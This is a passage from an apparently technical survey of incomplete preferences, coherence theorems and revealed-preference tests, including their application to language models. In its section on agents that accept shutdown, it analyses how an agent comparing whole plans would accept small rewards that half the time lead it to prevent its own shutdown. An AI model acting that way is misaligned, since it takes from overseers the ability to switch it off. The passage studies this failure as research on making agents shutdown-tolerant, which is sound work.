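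Wentworth's remark about indifference is harder to answer. By the theorem, any undominated plan for a finite problem is also best under some completion of the agent's ranking. An agent that adopted that completion and followed the same plan would lose nothing by its own standards. The agent therefore has no reason to preserve the gaps in its ranking, even though it doesn't need to fill them. Thornley agrees that this indifference is a problem for his proposal and says he has not yet found a way around it.

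### Permitted choices and actual choices

An agent can act as if it had complete preferences without having them. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, makes this point about people who decide by Wald's method when they do not know the probabilities. Their preferences may not fit expected utility, but they always choose as if they were maximising it, even if they pick the option with the best worst case.

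Gillen similarly concluded that, as far as he could tell, an agent that follows the Caprice Rule would behave just like an agent with complete preferences. The theorem supports this conclusion for a single plan in a finite problem if the plan is stochastically undominated and the agent could have used mixed strategies.

Petersen replies that a single plan does not reveal an agent's preferences, because the agent may have been allowed to choose a different one. Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality rule (DSM) also excludes plans that were worse than another at the start. Suppose the agent can have mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy, and DSM allows either pepperoni or anchovy. If the agent takes anchovy today, an onlooker might conclude that it prefers anchovy to pepperoni, but it may take pepperoni when it faces the same choice tomorrow.

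*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses the term "trammelling" for the worry that repeated choices will gradually fill in the agent's ranking. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley accepts that the Caprice Rule can have this effect, because each option the agent turns down limits what it may choose later. But he thinks the ranking would become complete only after the agent had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

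Petersen argues that there is no trammelling if the agent knows the decision tree. Suppose it can take pepperoni now or wait and choose between mushroom and anchovy. If it waits, it must take anchovy, because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni it gave up. From then on it acts as if it ranked anchovy above mushroom. But pepperoni and anchovy were both permitted at the start, and mushroom never was. Petersen likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was arbitrary.

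Surprises can cause trammelling. Suppose an agent chooses anchovy over mushroom, expecting no further choices, and is then offered a mushroom pizza with a slice missing. It cannot compare the damaged pizza with its anchovy, but it is no longer free to choose between them. It must refuse the offer, because the damaged pizza is worse than the whole mushroom pizza it turned down.

Petersen proves limits on this effect for agents with transitive preferences in trees without chance moves:

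- If the surprise brings no new outcomes, there is no trammelling.
- If it brings new outcomes, the agent can still choose freely between options that it cannot compare with one another, provided that it knows of nothing better than any of them.
- Suppose the outcomes fall into groups, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but none in different groups. Then there are always at least as many outcomes between which it can choose freely as there are groups.

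Mushroom and pepperoni form one group and anchovy another, so the agent is always free to choose either pepperoni or anchovy. The result about groups requires the outcomes to fall into separate groups. Adding sausage breaks this condition, because the agent can compare sausage with both mushroom and anchovy but cannot compare mushroom with anchovy.

Petersen left surprises in trees with chance moves for later work, and the argument about known trees with chance moves is conceptual, not a formal proof. In the coin-toss example, the agent may follow either KK or HH in each copy of the problem taken separately, but in the combined tree stochastic dominance rules out KK on heads with HH on tails. The agent can still choose among many plans, but its choice for heads now restricts its choice for tails. Gillen is therefore right that each undominated plan looks like that of a utility maximiser,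 and Petersen is right that the agent's preferences do not determine which one. Predicting what the agent will do in a new problem requires knowing which plans it may choose, as well as the plan it followed before.

### Agents that accept shutdown

Thornley wants an agent that cannot compare outcomes in which someone presses its shutdown button with outcomes in which nobody does, so that it will not spend resources influencing the button. In a reply to Petersen, Wentworth said that for this purpose the difference between permitted and actual choices does not matter. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, it might pick a plan that ensures nobody presses the button.

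The coin-toss test gives a more specific reason for concern. Suppose there is a one-half chance that someone will press the shutdown button unless the agent intervenes. In either case, the agent can get a small reward for reversing what would have happened, by preventing the press or causing one. Accepting the reward in both cases keeps the probability of a press at one half and adds a reward each time, so it stochastically dominates refusing in both. An agent that compares whole plans in this way would accept, and half the time it would prevent its own shutdown.

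Gaps in the ranking are therefore not enough to keep the agent from interfering. Petersen agrees, and points out that Thornley's design also sets conditions on how the agent chooses between lotteries. On this view, the gaps serve only to make the agent willing to move probability between earlier and later shutdown times. When replying to Wentworth, Petersen had not yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it followed both DSM and Thornley's other conditions.

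## Testing utility maximisation from observed behaviour

An observer who does not know an agent's preferences has to test whether any utility function could explain the agent's actions. Two kinds of function can explain any actions, so the observer learns nothing from finding that one of them fits. If every outcome has the same utility, every action is optimal. AI Impacts pointed out that if utility may depend on whole histories, some function rates the observed history above all others.

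Allowing a reward at every step has the same effect. Yudkowsky's trader, for example, swaps pizzas in a circle and ends up a penny poorer. We can make this behaviour optimal by giving a large reward for each swap the trader made and nothing for any other action. If a later reward could make a different action optimal now, we can increase the earlier rewards. This works for any behaviour, so a useful test must limit in advance what utility may depend on and must exclude the constant utility function.

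### A theorem about final states

Wentworth's "toy coherence theorem" applies to a decision problem that runs in steps up to a final time. The agent sees the full state, and the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. Utility depends only on the final state. According to the theorem, some strategies are optimal only if every final state has the same utility, and these are exactly the strategies whose conflicting choices link all the final states together.

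The proof works backwards from the end:

1. Let V(*s*, *t*) be the best final value the agent can reach from state *s* at time *t*. It equals the highest V(*s′*, *t* + 1) among the states *s′* that the agent can move to next. A strategy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest V.
2. Suppose that the agent can move to either *x* or *y* from two different states, and that it goes to *x* from one and to *y* from the other. The first choice requires V(*x*) ≥ V(*y*), and the second requires V(*y*) ≥ V(*x*). The two must be equal.
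3. From *x*, the strategy leads to some final state, and from *y* it leads to another. If the strategy is optimal, the values of these final states are V(*x*) and V(*y*), so they are equal too.
4. These ties form chains. If the chains connect every final state, only constant values are left.
5. If they do not, the final states fall into at least two groups. We can put the groups in an order that agrees with the agent's choices and use each group's position as its value.

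Step 5 works only if longer cycles also count as ties. An agent might choose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x* in three different places. It never makes opposite choices between the same two states, but its choices still imply V(*x*) ≥ V(*y*) ≥ V(*z*) ≥ V(*x*), so all three states have equal value.

The simplest strategy that the theorem rules out is never moving. If the agent can reach every state at every step but always stays put, each state must be at least as good as every other, so they all have the same value.

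Wentworth and Lorell's veto rule can pass or fail the test depending on which choices the observer sees. Suppose the pair hold one pizza and get a single offer, and an observer sees what they do for every combination of mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni. They refuse to swap between mushroom and anchovy in either direction, so these two must have equal values. They also refuse to swap between anchovy and pepperoni in either direction, so all three values must be equal, and the pair fail the test. Now suppose all three pizzas are always on offer. The pair then swap mushroom for pepperoni, but keep anchovy or pepperoni if they already have it. The observer learns only that anchovy and pepperoni are equally good and that mushroom is no better, so the pair pass, for example with values of 0 for mushroom and 1 for the others.

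The failure does indicate a loss. If chance picks one of the six combinations with equal probability, the pair could agree to trade mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni. They would then end up with anchovy just as often as before, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom one time in six.

Wentworth's theorem involves no traders or adversaries, which is his reply to the common objection that nobody actually offers people circular trades. The theorem does assume there are no rewards along the way, so he thinks coherence arguments apply mainly to agents that act now to influence a distant result. It also allows for small mistakes. If every choice is within ε of the best one, conflicting choices show that two values differ by at most ε.

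### Why hidden state breaks the proof

Step 2 assumes that V(*x*) is the same number wherever the agent comes from. This is true if the agent can see everything that affects what happens next. If part of the state is hidden, the value of a move depends on the agent's beliefs, which may differ between two occasions that look the same to an observer. Wentworth says some randomness in the transitions is easy to add, but uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". A better theorem would ideally derive the agent's probabilities as well as its values. It would also have to allow for agents that store information in the world for later use.

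A pizza agent that follows XK swaps its mushroom pizza after a notice and keeps it after a blank board. An observer who doesn't know about the board sees the agent with the same pizza and the same offer each day, sometimes swapping and sometimes not. A utility maximiser with Wentworth's values would make exactly these choices, even though they seem to conflict to the observer. With mushroom at 0, swapping is worth 0.6 after a notice and −0.6 after a blank board.

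We adapt an example from *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2011). One of two closed boxes holds a sausage pizza and the other a cheese pizza. The sausage pizza is in the left box half the time. A diner opens the left box on 90% of the days when the sausage pizza is there, and on 70% of the days when it is in the right box. The diner therefore gets sausage 90% of the time when it is on the left but only 30% of the time when it is on the right. Someone who assumed the diner could see into the boxes would conclude that the diner's preference had reversed.

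A diner who always prefers sausage but gets only a weak hint about where it is could behave in the same way. When this diner opens the left box, the chance of finding sausage is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. When the diner opens the right box, it is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 75%. In both cases, the diner opens the box that is more likely to contain sausage, given the hint.

### The no-improving-switches condition

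Caplin and Martin turn this idea into a test. The observer knows which hidden state occurred on each occasion, but not what the agent had noticed when it acted. The data are the frequencies *P*(*a*, *ω*) with which action *a* and hidden state *ω* occur together. Let *x*(*a*, *ω*) be the outcome of action *a* in state *ω*. The condition, which they call No Improving Action Switches (NIAS), is that for every action *a* that the agent takes and every alternative *a′*,

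Σ_ω *P*(*a*, *ω*) *u*(*x*(*a*, *ω*)) ≥ Σ_ω *P*(*a*, *ω*) *u*(*x*(*a′*, *ω*)).

In other words, replacing *a* with *a′* on every occasion when the agent chose *a* must not raise its average utility. At least one of the inequalities must be strict, which excludes the constant utility function. The inequalities are linear in the utilities, so we can use a linear programme to check whether any utility function satisfies them.

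Caplin and Martin prove that a utility function satisfies these inequalities if and only if the data fit an agent that has some private information, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises the expected value of that function. One direction is simple. If the agent chose *a* after several signals, *a* was the best action after each of them, so it is the best on average across them.

The other direction uses an agent whose only signal is a recommended action. In each hidden state, the agent gets each recommendation as often as the observer saw that action in that state. After a recommendation to take *a*, the agent assigns state *ω* the probability *P*(*a*, *ω*) divided by the total frequency of *a*. The inequalities then mean that following the recommendation is always optimal.

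To apply the test to the notice-board problem, we can treat K, H and X as the actions and the second trader's plans as the hidden state. On days when he stays at home, H and X look the same, so suppose that the agent writes down its plan each morning and that the observer reads it later. The observer knows nothing about the board. An agent that follows XK chooses X with frequency 0.4 on days when the trader comes and 0.1 on days when he doesn't, and K with frequencies 0.1 and 0.4. For KX these numbers are the other way round. With mushroom at 0, pepperoni at 1 and anchovy at *b*, the inequalities become:

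| Switch | If the agent follows XK | If the agent follows KX |
|---|---|---|
| From X to K | *b* ≥ −4 | *b* ≥ −1/4 |
| From X to H | *b* ≤ 1 | *b* ≤ 1 |
| From K to X | *b* ≤ −1/4 | *b* ≤ −4 |
| From K to H | *b* ≤ 0 | *b* ≤ 0 |

XK passes if *b* is between −4 and −1/4, the same range we found when we knew about the board. KX fails because *b* cannot be both at least −1/4 and at most −4. Dropping the assumption that pepperoni is better than mushroom does not help, since the only remaining solution makes all three pizzas equally good.

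The observer's ignorance of the board matters more when the agent does the same thing every day. If the agent follows XX, the test allows any *b* from −1 to 1, but an observer who knew that the agent had read the board could narrow this to between −1/4 and 1. For example, if *b* were −0.5, an agent with no notice to read would do best by always choosing X, but an agent that could read the board would do better with XK.

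The test also assumes that the agent understands what its signals mean. An agent that wrongly thinks a notice means the second trader is probably staying at home would choose KX, even if it had the same values as a better-informed agent for whom XK is best. The test therefore cannot show whether KX fails because of the agent's beliefs or its preferences.

An agent with gaps in its preferences may pass or fail. If it always follows XK, it passes, although it has no value for anchovy. If it follows KK on half the days and HH on the rest, it fails, because comparing K with H requires *b* = 0 but comparing K with X requires *b* ≤ −1. This result agrees with the coin-toss test, in which XX dominated the same combination.

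### How people and machines do on the test

In an experiment that Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalyse, people looked at a screen with 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned them a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning a cash prize. With the lowest reward, the frequencies were:

| | 49 red | 51 red |
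|---|---|---|
| Answered "49" | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Answered "51" | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Replacing every "49" with "51" would have reduced the frequency of correct answers in the first row from 0.37 to 0.20, and replacing every "51" with "49" would also have lowered accuracy. The participants therefore passed the test, even though they were wrong a third of the time.

Caplin and colleagues also propose a stricter condition, which holds exactly when the agent chooses among a fixed set of ways to learn about the hidden state. The same people failed this test. They were right 67% of the time with the lowest reward and 75% of the time with the highest, so they could have done better with the lowest reward by paying as much attention as they did with the highest. This needn't be a mistake, since attention takes effort, and the data fit a model that weighs the effort of getting information against the reward.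 Caplin and colleagues report that a machine-learning model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays also passes the basic test and fails the stricter one.

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) sets out these conditions as a test for language-model agents. The test yields a set of possible utility functions, and the paper suggests two ways to choose one when an application needs a single function.

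### Hidden state inside the agent

The agent can also have internal state that the observer does not see. Wentworth's example is a financial market, which is hard to exploit but in general has no utility function over what it holds, because its trades depend on how wealth is divided among the people in it.

A tiny market shows how this works. Two traders hold 12 slices of mushroom pizza and 12 slices of anchovy pizza between them. The first always spends three quarters of his wealth on mushroom and the rest on anchovy, and the second does the reverse. Let *p* be the price of a mushroom slice in anchovy slices, and let θ be the first trader's share of their total wealth. Their spending on mushroom must equal the value of the mushroom slices:

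(1/4 + θ/2)(12*p* + 12) = 12*p*

If the first trader has a quarter of the wealth, a mushroom slice is worth *p* = 3/5 of an anchovy slice. If he has three quarters, *p* = 5/3. When an outsider offers one anchovy slice for one mushroom slice, the market accepts in the first case, but in the second it refuses and would prefer the reverse trade. An observer who can see only the total of 12 slices of each kind will find that the market's preferences change for no apparent reason.

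The division of wealth depends on earlier trades, so the market's behaviour depends on its past. The observer can explain this behaviour by adding the division of wealth to the state. Two states then have the same 24 slices, and the market has no preference between them, because moving in either direction would make one of the traders poorer and that trader would refuse. A missing preference between internal states can therefore look like inconsistent behaviour from outside.

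The same method works for any behaviour that depends on the past. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. The modeller can split "New York" into two states, one for each route. When a reader asked why a model should leave internal facts out of the preferences just because they are hard to observe, Wentworth replied that what matters is whether anyone can offer them in a trade. A market can choose between portfolios, but it cannot choose how to divide its own wealth without ceasing to work as a market.

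Some behaviour of this kind has a simpler explanation. Another reader described an agent that always wants a topping it has not yet tried. Wentworth would model this agent as uncertain about the toppings and learning from each one, which is an ordinary case of hidden information. An agent's memory can have the same effect. In the souring tree, an observer who arrives after the first swap does not know which pizza the agent gave up, so the agent's choices about the damaged pizza may look inconsistent.

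### Telling incomparability from indifference

An agent that chooses each of two options about half the time may be indifferent, unable to compare them, or inconsistent. Economists usually try to identify indifference by letting people choose more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gave 138 people 50 menus, each containing two to four pairs of gift cards, and let them select as many pairs as they liked. At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random. People who had selected every pair on it got a random pair. The others chose again, and lost some money if they picked a pair they had not selected before.

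For 100 of the 138 people, removing at most 15 of their 50 choices made the rest fit a utility function. Of those 100, 83 were indifferent between at least two options, according to the ranking that best fitted their choices. But inferring indifference from these choices assumes they were utility maximisers. Someone who cannot compare a bookshop card with a coffee card may also select both, because neither is worse than the other.

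The small-improvement test can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options here too. If the experimenter adds a pound to one option, only someone who cannot compare them has a reason to keep choosing both.

Random mistakes complicate this, because people sometimes choose the worse of two similar options. Suppose the observer fits a model in which each option has an average value plus random noise:

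Pr(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here *μ* is an option's average value, *σ* measures how noisy its value is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, mushroom and anchovy could have an average of 0 and pepperoni an average of 1, with noise of 0.3 for mushroom and pepperoni and 10 for anchovy. Pepperoni then beats mushroom 99% of the time but beats anchovy only 54% of the time. This looks just like the pizza agent's gap, even though the model ranks every pair by average value.

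To rule out this explanation, the observer can improve each option in turn. Suppose the agent nearly always chooses pepperoni over mushroom and a better anchovy pizza over the ordinary one, but chooses about evenly between either anchovy pizza and either of the other two. Given these near-even choices, the first preference requires the value of anchovy to be much noisier than that of mushroom, and the second requires the reverse. No version of the model with independent noise can fit both.

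### What completeness means in tests on language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind on language models. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped, combined the answers into probabilities and fitted the noisy-value model above. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each comparison were a separate coin toss.

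This is strong evidence against frequent cycles but little evidence about gaps, because a model that cannot compare two outcomes still has to choose one. If it always picks whichever comes first, combining the results from both orders gives each outcome a probability of one half, which looks like indifference. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's average confidence as a stand-in for completeness, and find that larger models are more decisive. They acknowledge that this does not show whether the resulting preferences are coherent.

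Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms:

- For completeness, they asked the same question twice with the options in opposite orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model passed if it chose the same option both times. Changing its choice with the order counted as a violation, and so did answering that the options were incomparable.
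- For transitivity, they asked about all three pairs in a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, or staying silent with the same result.
- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a lottery between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A model passed if its choice switched only once.
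- For independence, they checked whether mixing two options with the same third option reversed the model's choice.

Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than those that did not. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the models were prompted to maximise their money, so these tests measure how well a model follows that goal rather than whether it has consistent preferences of its own. Models can also take the questions too literally. One sample answer to a choice between $20 and $30 was indifference, because the model could not actually receive any money.

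*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines completeness differently, as the share of the model's probability that goes to tokens standing for one of the options. A model that always answers "A" or "B" gets a perfect score. If it always chose the first option, it could still fail Tak and colleagues' test, and Mazeika and colleagues' procedure would record it as undecided about every pair. None of the three measures would reliably detect the pattern in the small-improvement test.

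Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the details of Mazeika and colleagues' questions and concluded that the earlier claims of coherence may have been too strong. Like Tak and colleagues, they found models were more consistent when they had time to reason. Leading models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the older compliance figures are a poor guide to how current models would do.

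### Tests based on representation theorems

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a more systematic approach based on representation theorems. A representation theorem states that behaviour satisfies certain conditions if and only if some utility function, some set of beliefs, or both can explain it. If a model's answers meet the conditions, no further test of the same answers can show that the model is irrational in that sense. The researcher can generate the questions automatically and doesn't need to know the correct answers. Andrews discusses three such theorems, each with a measure of how far the answers are from meeting its conditions.

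The first, by Bruno de Finetti, concerns stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that the second trader will come and 0.6 that he will not. If it takes bets at these odds, someone who stakes 50 cents against each event wins 5 cents whether or not he comes. Andrews's measure is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which is 0.05 here. It is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent.

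The second, by Sydney Afriat, concerns spending. Suppose someone with $12 buys 2 anchovy slices and 5 mushroom slices when anchovy costs $1 a slice and mushroom $2, but 5 anchovy and 2 mushroom when the prices are reversed. Each time, the other purchase would have cost only $9, so no utility function on which more pizza is better can explain both choices. The usual measure of consistency is the largest fraction of the budget at which the contradiction disappears, which here is 9/12 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the choices are consistent, apart from exact ties in cost.

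Andrews recounts that Chen and colleagues used this measure in 2023 to test GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They gave it budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average score was above 0.997 in each, higher than that of human subjects in similar experiments. But the test used only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the model had limited opportunity to contradict itself.

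The third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests beliefs and utilities together. The agent divides money between claims that each pay out in only one state of the world. Suppose that when both claims cost the same, the agent buys more of the one that pays if the second trader comes. Later, the claim that pays if he stays at home costs twice as much as the other, and the agent buys more of that one. If the agent does not like risk, the first choice implies that it thinks he is at least as likely to come as to stay at home, and the second that he is at least twice as likely to stay at home, so no single belief fits both choices. The NIAS condition, by contrast, assumes that the agent knows the true frequencies. Andrews notes that nobody appears to have tried tests like Echenique and Saito's on language models.

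The tests differ in how much they involve the features that make the pizza problem difficult:

| Test | Does one choice limit the next? | Does the agent face a hidden state? |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues: pairs of outcomes | No | No |
| Tak and colleagues: four axioms | No | No |
| Tak and colleagues: two urns | No | Yes, but it gets no signal |
| Chen and colleagues: budgets | No | No |
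| Echenique and Saito: claims | No | Yes, but it gets no signal |
| Caplin and Martin: NIAS | Only if the actions are whole plans | Yes, and it may have private signals |

In the urn test, a model could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn that was half red or from one with an unknown mixture. Most models nearly always chose the known urn, and one apparent exception was following the order of the options. Tak and colleagues describe the preference for the known urn as aversion to ambiguity, but a utility maximiser who suspected that fewer than half of the balls in the second urn were red would also choose the first. To rule this out, a tester would have to offer the same choice with a bet on the other colour. A model that strictly preferred the known urn both times could not be acting on a single belief about the unknown one.

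Andrews also cites work by Chadwick and colleagues, who do use sequences of trades and point out that someone can extract money from language models with circular preferences. To test for gaps in preferences instead, one could offer a model the souring and sweetening trades, check each comparison separately with small improvements, and see whether the model avoids the losses when it knows which offers are coming.

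Passing all of these tests would not show what a model values. Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model could have terrible beliefs and goals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. The theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budgets, while the tests treat a prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. A model's answers in different roles need not agree, so Andrews recommends giving it a fixed role within each batch of questions.
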